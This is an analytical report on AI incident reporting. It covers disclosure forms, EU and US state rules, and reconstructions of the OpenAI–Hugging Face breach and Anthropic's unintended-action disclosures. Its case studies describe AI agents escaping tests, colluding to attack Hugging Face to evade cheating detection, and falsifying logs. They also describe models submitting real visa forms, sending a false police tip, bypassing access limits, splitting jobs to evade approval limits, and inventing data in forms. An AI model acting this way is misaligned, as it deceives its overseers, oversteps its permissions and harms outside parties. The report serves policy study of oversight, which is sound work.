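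A program can also agree with the database often without finding any work-zone crashes. Nearly 98% of the crashes happened outside a work zone, so a program that always gave the most common answer would have matched the database 76.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the best model. After correction for chance, the best model's agreement was 0.275 and the keyword program's was 0.264.

The models might have done better with one narrative at a time. The researchers uploaded a year's narratives at once, about 500 on average, and ran each file only once. Even so, a general-purpose model isn't always the best tool. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and Chen in which a smaller model, trained specifically to spot crashes caused by earlier crashes, beat prompted language models at a fraction of their cost.

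### When the form has no room for "unknown"

The models in the crash study could mark an answer as unknown. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what happens when a form doesn't allow this. One test document was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but none of the replies' text. Usman asked 13 models how people had reacted, varying only the required answer format.

| Format of the answer | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nine open-weight models |
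|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2% | 0% | 65–100% |
| Fields that allow "insufficient evidence" | 0% | 9% | 60–100% |
| Required fields with no such option | 100% | 13% | 100% |

The percentages show how often each model invented a reaction. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it almost always said that the post didn't contain the answer, but it filled in the required fields anyway. Opus 4.8 mostly wrote an explanation where the program expected data, which is more honest but would stop an automatic system from working. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but not for the open-weight models, which are mostly small and cheap to run. A direct instruction not to infer people's feelings made no difference for four of the six models tested on the required fields.

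The type of field mattered too. Usman also had GPT-5.5 fill in customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it chose a mood for the customer from the fixed list. In the box for a representative quote, it wrote that no quote was available, because a text box, unlike a list, leaves room to explain. The clinic's form could cause the same problem if "number of people harmed" required a number. The software might well enter 1, since the narrative mentions one patient.

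These were small tests on documents that Usman designed to be unanswerable, so they don't show how often models invent answers in ordinary use. The risk also exists outside rigid forms. *BRQGen* (Sungur, Köşüş and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a language model tried to improve software bug reports without consulting the people who wrote them, and the incidence of wrong information rose from 2.9% to 13.7%.

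### Full records that leave out the main point

*Evaluation Cards* shows what automatic filling can do and how it can mislead. Few people have adopted earlier documentation forms that they had to fill in by hand, so the project gathers existing test results and benchmark descriptions. Software matches the different names sources use for the same model or benchmark, then combines everything into one record. It also flags missing test settings and notes whether the developer or an outsider reported each score.

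In samples of 200 names of each kind, the software correctly identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of measures such as accuracy, and 77.4% of benchmarks. If it treats two different benchmarks as one, a reader may think that two organisations got conflicting scores on the same test. The project keeps the original names beside the matched ones, so people can trace these mistakes.

Most benchmarks in the collection have little documentation. The median record has only 10.7% of 28 listed fields filled in. The exceptions are mostly benchmarks that another program, Auto-BenchmarkCards, has described using papers and web pages. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, the 64 with such a description scored 93% on completeness, and the others scored 11%. So a benchmark's completeness score depends largely on whether a program has written a description of it.

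That program checks its text for factual accuracy, but the researchers warn that an accurate field still passes when it omits something more important. Suppose the booking agent's "limitations" field read "The agent handles appointments in English only", and that this was true and linked to the right page of the manual. The field would pass even if the manual warned, ten pages later, that the agent sometimes splits large jobs to get past approval limits.

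The researchers also worry about what they call safetywashing, where developers present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing. So they give no grades or pass marks, but they concede that they can't fully prevent the misreading.

Language models could make box-ticking more common by removing the effort that now limits it. Many publishers leave sections of a model card empty rather than spend time on them. These gaps are unhelpful, but they show that nobody did the work. If software fills every section with fluent text, readers can no longer tell. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is already happening. Requiring a source for every field would help, because a second program could flag any field without one, but the company would still choose which documents the language model could read.

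### Asking the reporter instead

Software can also check a draft and prompt the reporter for missing information. The reporter may know it and can add it before they forget.

A hospital in Singapore uses a version of this design. In *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, nursing supervisors investigating falls and medication errors spoke their findings aloud, guided by prompts about causes, contributing factors and actions. The software turned the speech into a structured draft and left a marker wherever it found no answer to an important question. The supervisor had to correct the draft and deal with every marker before submitting it.

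Two reviewers compared 75 of these reports with 75 that supervisors had written in free text before the system existed. They scored completeness on nine items worth up to two points each. The average total rose from 11.8 to 13.6, although the new reports weren't longer than the old ones. The description of events barely improved, because it was already nearly complete. The explanation of causes matters more for preventing the next accident, and its score rose from 1.00 to 1.33 out of 2. When the reviewers rescored 60 reports with all headings removed, most of the gain in completeness remained, so layout alone didn't explain it.

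The comparison has several weaknesses. Supervisors chose whether to use the system, and those who did produced only about 40% of the eligible reports, so they may already have been keener on documentation. No supervisor contributed reports to both groups. The researchers also finalised the scoring list after the prompts and based both on the same World Health Organization guidance, an overlap much like the one in the ultrasound trial. Most importantly, nobody checked accuracy, because the system didn't keep the recordings. The study also can't separate the effect of the missing-information markers from that of the prompts or the supervisors' own editing.

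*Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (Carr, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares follow-up questions with a form more directly. In its experiment, 24 people reported two invented scams, one through an online form and one through a chatbot. The form had multiple-choice questions followed by a box for a description. The chatbot asked people to describe what happened in their own words, then asked about missing details one at a time. Its reports contained 84% of the expected details on average, compared with 75% for the form, and varied less from person to person.

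Fourteen participants preferred the chatbot overall and nine preferred the form. Some found the chatbot slow, and one said it never asked for a confirmation code they could have provided. Another didn't want to give a chatbot a gift card number after just "losing" one to a scammer. Participants worked from a description of the scam, which real victims don't have. Carr and colleagues cite earlier research in which follow-up questions made reports more complete but sometimes less accurate, much as the police interview did for witnesses.

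Software developers have tried to automate follow-up questions for bug reports, which resemble reports of AI failures. Sungur and colleagues collected 429 incomplete reports from two open-source projects, and the questions maintainers had asked about them. Several language models then wrote their own questions about the reports, which covered 35% to 52% of the maintainers' questions. The model with the best coverage matched 64% of the questions already on the project's standard form, but only 46% of the more specific ones. The specific questions would matter most for an AI incident form, because they deal with what the form's designer didn't foresee.

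The models were also poor at deciding whether a report needed any questions. The best scored 49% on a measure that balances complete and incomplete reports. Counting only serious gaps raised the top score to 74%, but the researchers chose that rule after seeing the results. A system that asks many unnecessary questions could put people off reporting, just as a long form can.

Asking early seems to help. In one of the projects, authors who answered typically took 31 minutes when the maintainer asked within an hour of the report, and almost ten hours when the maintainer waited more than four hours. Maintainers may respond faster to authors who are still online, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. But *FeedAIde* (2026), which presents a tool that questions app users before they submit feedback, cites research showing that many people never answer questions sent later.

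All of these reporters had some reason to help. But a company can answer a chatbot as evasively as it answers a form, and it can use its own language model to write the answers. Follow-up questions got companies to clarify and correct their answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but people, not a chatbot, asked those questions, and the companies knew the result would be published.

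## What do AI laws and codes require developers to fill in or write out?

Taking part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is voluntary, but laws in the EU, California and New York require some disclosures. These laws mostly use short fields for facts about how a developer built a model, and let the developer explain in prose why it considers the model safe. Developers must report an incident only if it is serious enough, and the report must include a few basic facts and an account of what happened.

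### Documentation in Europe

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details what developers of these models should record. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, or find another way to comply. The Code provides two of the EU's three main documents, and the European Commission provides the template for the third.

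| Document | Fields | Prose | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Names, dates, model size, types of input and output, computing power, energy | Short descriptions of design, training and data | Regulators on request; companies that build on the model get part of it |
| Public summary of training data | Size bands, types of data, names of large datasets and websites | Short descriptions of data collection and filtering | Everyone |
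| Safety and Security Model Report | Very few | A long argument that the risks are acceptable | The EU's AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary |

In the Model Documentation Form, developers mainly enter facts, such as the model's size in parameters. They also write narrative answers to prompts, with recommended lengths from about 20 words on the model's architecture to a few hundred on its training. In one of these answers, they explain how and why they made their main design choices.

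The form also handles some missing information sensibly. A developer that can't estimate the energy it used because a cloud company won't share the figures can enter "N/A", but it must state what information it lacks. A regulator can then follow up with the cloud company. However, the form has no entry for the results of safety tests.

Developers have to publish the training-data summary, so it is the easiest of the three for outsiders to check. Some of its fields are too coarse to be very useful. The middle band for the amount of text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so a developer that used two billion tokens and one that used nine trillion would tick the same box.

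The fields for web data are more specific. Developers have to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each, although smaller companies can list fewer. A newspaper could search that list for its own domain. For data licensed from copyright holders, developers only have to confirm that they have licences and state which types of data these cover, without naming the copyright holders.

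The third document, the Model Report, applies only to the most powerful models. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers who sign the Code agree to send the report to the AI Office, normally before they release the model in the EU. The report has required topics but is mostly argued prose. The developer has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For each relevant test, the developer also has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

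These two requirements correspond to gaps that Reed and colleagues found in all three of the 2025 reports they graded, so the AI Office may now have information that readers of system cards don't. Requiring random samples also makes it harder for developers to choose only flattering examples, as long as they do pick the samples at random.

### Documentation in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report with each new model. Some of the report's contents, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, would fit in form fields. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

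*California SB 53* (2025) calls in its findings for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law standardises the topics developers must cover much more than what they write about them. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

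This was partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims, but treats the amount of detail a company should provide as an open question. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The penalties should discourage companies from lying, but not from writing boilerplate.

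There is little public evidence of how well developers fill in these documents, mainly because so few of them are public. Regulators hold the completed Model Documentation Forms, and California keeps its incident reports confidential. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, which may show how many reports it received but probably not how informative they were.

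In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

### What an incident report has to contain

The EU's Code requires much more information about an incident than the two American laws.

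| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Essentially the same as California's |
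| Contents | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model involved, response, root cause, related near misses | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description |
| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
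| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | DIGIT, a new state agency |

Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline from the start of 2027. California accepts reports from developers and the public through an online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A member of the public can't be expected to know whether an incident involved a company's internal use of a model, so that question needs an "unknown" option.

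California's "short and plain" description is a prompted narrative, but the prompt gives almost no guidance on what to include. The 120-word account of the clinic's booking agent would satisfy it, but so would two vague sentences. The law's list doesn't require the developer to explain why the incident happened or which safeguards failed. The EU's Code covers both under root cause, where a developer should describe the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

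The Code lets developers report in stages, because nobody can establish all that in a few days. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other types of harm. Updates are then due at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

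An early, incomplete report can be more useful than a late, thorough one. Fischer and Presta describe how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

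### Incidents below the threshold

A developer fills in an incident form only after deciding that the incident is reportable, so even a form with good questions collects nothing about incidents the developer decides are not reportable.

Three of California's four types of critical safety incident require actual harm. They are death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

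If the clinic's booking agent ran on a model covered by SB 53, the developer would not have to report that the agent split a job to get past its approval limit. Nobody has established that the patient's infection got worse, and there was no prospect of a catastrophe. Engineers at other companies would still want to know what the agent did.

A lower threshold can therefore matter more than a better form. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year, each with 20 facts worth knowing, and only two meet the threshold. With a form that brings out 95% of the facts, the regulator learns 38. If the threshold were lowered so that 100 incidents met it, the regulator would learn 600 even with a form that brought out only 30%. Many of those facts would be less important, but the regulator would have a much better chance of noticing that agents at several companies had started splitting jobs.

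Because of the threshold, a regulator that receives no reports also can't tell whether a developer had no accidents or many just below the threshold. California partly remedies this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summaries are required even if there has been no incident, but they needn't include a count of accidents.

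California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's threshold, and Fischer and Presta write that no case of AI agents breaking out has clearly met it.

In the EU, lawyers and analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, because it led to none of the listed harms. The European Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. OpenAI reported it anyway, but a company that didn't want to report a similar incident would have some room to argue that it doesn't have to.

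### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described several categories of actions that Claude models had taken without permission. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access.

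The best-known case involved US visas. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said the model sent one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

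In another case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model presented itself as someone who might know about the case.

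Neither case appears to meet California's threshold, since nobody was hurt and neither came close to a catastrophe. Anthropic disclosed them in free text of its own choosing and called their real-world impact minimal. It left out some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the number of visa applications and the months when the model sent them came from the State Department official. A form with fields for dates, number of occurrences and type of system could have recorded this without naming anyone.

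The police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report the false tip. Most of that delay came before detection. The model sent the tip in mid-July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. California's deadline runs from discovery, so even a much shorter deadline would have saved only some of the few days between detection and the report. To shorten the rest of the delay, a law would have to require better monitoring.

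The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI (which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI), responded to the disclosure the same day. It said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that its statement didn't specify any penalties. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, but it assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

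The next day, the federal standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. All ten are voluntary, in contrast to the task force's statement a week earlier.

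The document's most useful contribution to incident reporting is probably its definition of an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble such an incident, and the clinic's split cancellations would probably qualify too, if they counted as significant. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

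The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a webpage. This makes sense in principle, because a tricked agent needs a different fix from one that crosses a limit unprompted. But a company may not know which happened when it first reports, so a form based on this definition would need a "not yet known" option, or reporters would have to guess.

For now, NIST, NSA and CISA let companies set their own indicators and severity scores, so two companies could score the same event differently. Hoefer writes that the practices include tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, root-cause analysis and a report after the event. These should make any later narrative more accurate. Common federal reporting requirements are still some way off. NIST's November announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence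 collection and sharing incident information as areas for future work.

### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. The brief proposes changes to the American state laws and the EU rules. Three of its seven recommendations would directly change which facts regulators receive.

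One change would be to require developers to report near misses. Under the EU's Code, developers should currently mention near misses mainly as background to a serious incident, if they seem connected to it. A series of near misses that didn't lead to a serious incident could go unreported.

The brief also recommends covering incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face break-in, the visa applications and the false murder tip all happened during tests. California's law covers internal use, but only for incidents that meet its severity threshold. The EU's rules apply to models on the market, so they may not cover an accident with an unreleased model.

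Finally, GovAI wants laws to specify what data developers must keep. The EU's Code already tells developers to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, but that doesn't help if the logs are gone before anyone notices the incident. The false murder tip went unnoticed for more than 60 days, over twice as long as Anthropic normally kept such records in 2025. Anthropic evidently still had the records, perhaps because this was an internal test, but a company with a shorter retention period might have had no records to examine.

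GovAI also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, and a requirement that developers plan and carry out fixes. It suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly.

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. So a company's lawyers have good reason to make the narrative as short and bland as the law permits. GovAI's proposed safe harbor could change that, but if it is too generous, a negligent company could escape responsibility by reporting its own negligence. GovAI proposes only a pilot, which seems right given how little evidence there is.

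Confidential reporting is another partial answer, and California already offers it. It protects companies from embarrassment and keeps security flaws away from attackers, but other developers can't learn from reports they never see. GovAI wants laws to ensure that companies share the lessons. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, several developers already have an agreement to privately exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how much they use it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body behind the agreement, distinguishes this voluntary and often informal exchange from formal incident reporting. Companies may well be franker when they share information informally, but outsiders can't tell what they leave out.

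Near misses create the largest burden. An agent that runs thousands of tests a day may hit its limits constantly, and many of those events could count as "reasonably foreseeable" risks. If developers had to write a full narrative for each one, they would probably copy and paste, and regulators would struggle to find the important cases. Developers could instead use fields to report monthly counts by type of control, and write narratives only for new or serious kinds of failure. Companies' counts would be comparable only if they used the same definitions, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

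In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend tools that make reporting cheaper and common standards for reports. They also want reporting duties to extend beyond the companies that build models. When anyone can download and run a model, its developer may never find out that it has caused harm. In the clinic, for instance, the receptionist and the nurse saw the problem first, but under the state laws neither they nor the clinic would have to report it.

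Some developers may prefer to remove the risk instead of reporting on it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations after its review. That should prevent further accidental visa applications, but tests without the live web may also reveal less about how a model will behave when customers use it on the web.

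## What did each kind of report reveal about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. Over the next five weeks, OpenAI published a short notice, dated updates and a long technical report, and outside researchers published an even longer one. Nobody published a completed incident form, but the public documents contain enough information to fill one in.

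### From a short notice to 91 pages

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, in a notice of about 1,000 words, OpenAI (2026) identified GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model as the models behind the attack. The notice didn't include the dates of the attack or the number of agents involved.

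People in the industry quickly asked OpenAI for more details. One question in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report, updated its notice on 28 and 29 July, and described some of the earlier history at a security conference on 5 August.

On 26 August, OpenAI published the technical report, along with a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

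| Date | Author | Access | Length | Main addition to the written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own systems and staff | About 1,000 words | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI | The same, plus outside advisers | A few hundred words | The unreleased model was a research prototype; agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI | The same | 38 pages | Earlier warning signs, and when OpenAI noticed them |
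| 26 August | METR and Redwood | Six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | 91 pages | About 1,200 agents communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack |

The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. The three investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

Length is a poor guide to how much evidence a report contains. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report is almost all text, with a timeline at the end. Hugging Face's report, published on 29 July, is a few pages shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems.

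### One form, filled in twice

The form below combines the reporting items in the EU's Code and California's SB 53. The answers come only from public documents, so they don't show what OpenAI told the EU's AI Office.

| Item | Notice of 21 July | Reports of 26 August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Blank | Compromise of Hugging Face, 11–13 July; OpenAI's alert, 19 July; link to Hugging Face, 20 July | Filled |
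| Why the incident qualifies | Blank | Blank | None |
| Internal use of a model? | Yes, an internal test | Yes, an internal test | None |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" | GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5% of the agents) and a research model not meant for release (about 95%) | Corrected |
| Harm | Access to secret information and test solutions | Loss of credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories | More specific |
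| Victims | Hugging Face | Also a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of an unnamed service | Extended |
| Chain of events | A few undated paragraphs | Detailed timelines and an account of how the agents cooperated | Extended; motive revised |
| Response | Tighter controls; joint investigation with Hugging Face | Also a shutdown of the research model, wider monitoring and new rules for stopping tests | Extended |
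| Root cause: model outputs | Blank | Examples of the agents' messages and reasoning | Filled |
| Root cause: inputs | The general type of task | A summary of the instructions, but not the exact prompt | Still incomplete |
| Root cause: safeguards | Agents got past the network limits; OpenAI had reduced refusals for the test | Also, monitors of the agents' reasoning weren't running, and early warnings didn't end the tests | Extended |
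| Related near misses | Blank | Unapproved messages and internet access from May; a compromise of an internal OpenAI service in June | Filled |

Ten of the 12 answers changed. The four blanks in the July column are obvious in the form, but the same gaps are easy to miss in the notice. For example, the notice opens by saying that Hugging Face had disclosed the incident "last week", which dates the announcement but not the attack. OpenAI had connected its models to the attack only the day before, so it may not have established the dates yet. A blank wouldn't show whether that was the reason or OpenAI was withholding them.

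The field for why the incident qualifies is still blank. OpenAI called it "unprecedented" in July and a "warning shot" in August, but neither term is a legal category.

A true answer can also omit the most important part. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which would have been enough to fill in a field for who detected it. The August report adds that the alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

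The long reports also have gaps. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. METR and Redwood summarise the instructions, which told agents to solve each task only in the intended way, but readers can't check the wording from a summary. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI had counted four accounts on four other services, but the technical report describes two of these cases and gives no total.

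The research model has a different name in each August document. OpenAI calls it the "internal-only research model" in the technical report and "IM1" in the summary, and METR and Redwood call it "HPIM". Someone coding the documents separately could easily count three models. A field with one agreed identifier would prevent that.

The biggest correction concerns the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had wanted test solutions. METR and Redwood found that within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, because they feared it would detect their cheating, though OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they feared. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt,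 2026) adds that some agents had other reasons, including finding solutions to particular tasks.

OpenAI's August summary also says that most agents already had the right answers, but its technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. A form completed in July would have recorded the same mistaken motive as the notice, and an analyst might have counted the incident under a category such as "theft of test answers".

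### Findings without a field

The form has no field for some of the most important August findings, including how many agents took part and whether they cooperated. The correct entry for the models involved would be "GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model" whether there were two agents or 700. The agents were supposed to work separately, but together they achieved some things they probably couldn't have achieved alone.

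It also doesn't cover whether the records are reliable. METR and Redwood found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which agents had made the record of an action differ from what happened. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but an investigator who didn't know about them might trust every line of the logs.

METR and Redwood searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. An incident form would record this only if someone had thought to include a question about it.

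The agents didn't all behave alike, and a single entry for "model behaviour" would hide that. Of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. OpenAI quotes others that recognised the attack as unethical and refused.

A reporter could include all of this under "chain of events" on the form, but whether they do depends on what they know and think is relevant.

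### Time, access and independence

The August reports alone can't show that long prose works better than a short notice, because their writers also had more time and data. OpenAI's updates give some idea of how much the extra time helped. A week after the notice, the updates were still short free text, but OpenAI had corrected its description of the second model and added the four other services.

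The drafts by METR and Redwood show the effect of access more clearly, because the same three people answered the same questions in prose each time. During their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a much larger set, which they estimated covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some records. The third visit also gave them two more days, so better access wasn't the only change.

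The outside report's independence had mixed effects. Only that report gives the numbers of agents, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, while METR and Redwood found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI and the investigators may be referring to different logs. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document explains the difference.

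OpenAI itself disclosed the most embarrassing fact about its response. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and found that agents were passing messages, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. METR and Redwood were independent, but they had not agreed to examine how well OpenAI responded.

Comparing the main text of OpenAI's technical report with its closing timeline is a better test of format, because OpenAI published both on the same date and had the same access to evidence for each. The two don't contain the same facts. The timeline lists nearly 70 events, each with a date and time. It starts on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to a shared internal service, while the account in the main text starts on 8 May.

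The timeline omits the alert of 27 June and the decision not to stop the test. It also omits that in late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The main text includes all of this. The timeline's heading, "Key Technical Events", may explain why it leaves out a staff decision, although it includes some later actions by staff. Someone who read only the timeline would know precisely when the agents acted, but not that people had missed chances to stop them.

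Specific questions helped the outside team too. METR and Redwood had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour. An earlier, more general search for deception had missed the falsified records, so they added a search for tampering, which led them to the 96 cases. They warn that the model made many errors and that they had to rely on it heavily because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

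Time and access probably explain most of the difference between what was reported in July and in August. No form could have made OpenAI report the number of agents on 21 July if nobody had counted them. Format seems to have had more effect on which known facts each document included and how easily readers could spot the missing ones.

### What the outside team could not examine

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It agreed with METR and Redwood on seven questions, which covered:

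- the models involved
- their instructions
- the sequence of events
- the agents' reasoning
- any concealment
- any collaboration
- whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, a question OpenAI asked them to add.

The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The dates covered also excluded the agents' messages during training in May and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The team couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

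OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, except a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. The team paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, as well as some figures, to protect its intellectual property.

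The outside report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. This works like a "withheld" option on a form, but it covers only those conclusions, so it doesn't help with questions the agreement excluded.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its staff acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

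Critics thought the investigation's terms were too narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes objections to the six days on site and the exclusion of earlier events. A comment on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* calls for editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, argues that outsiders still don't know enough about what happened inside OpenAI before and after the attack.

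OpenAI originally offered the team two days on site but later invited it back twice. The team made some of its most important findings on the final visit.

### Log every incident, investigate the worst

METR has proposed combining brief records with long investigations. Companies would log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them.

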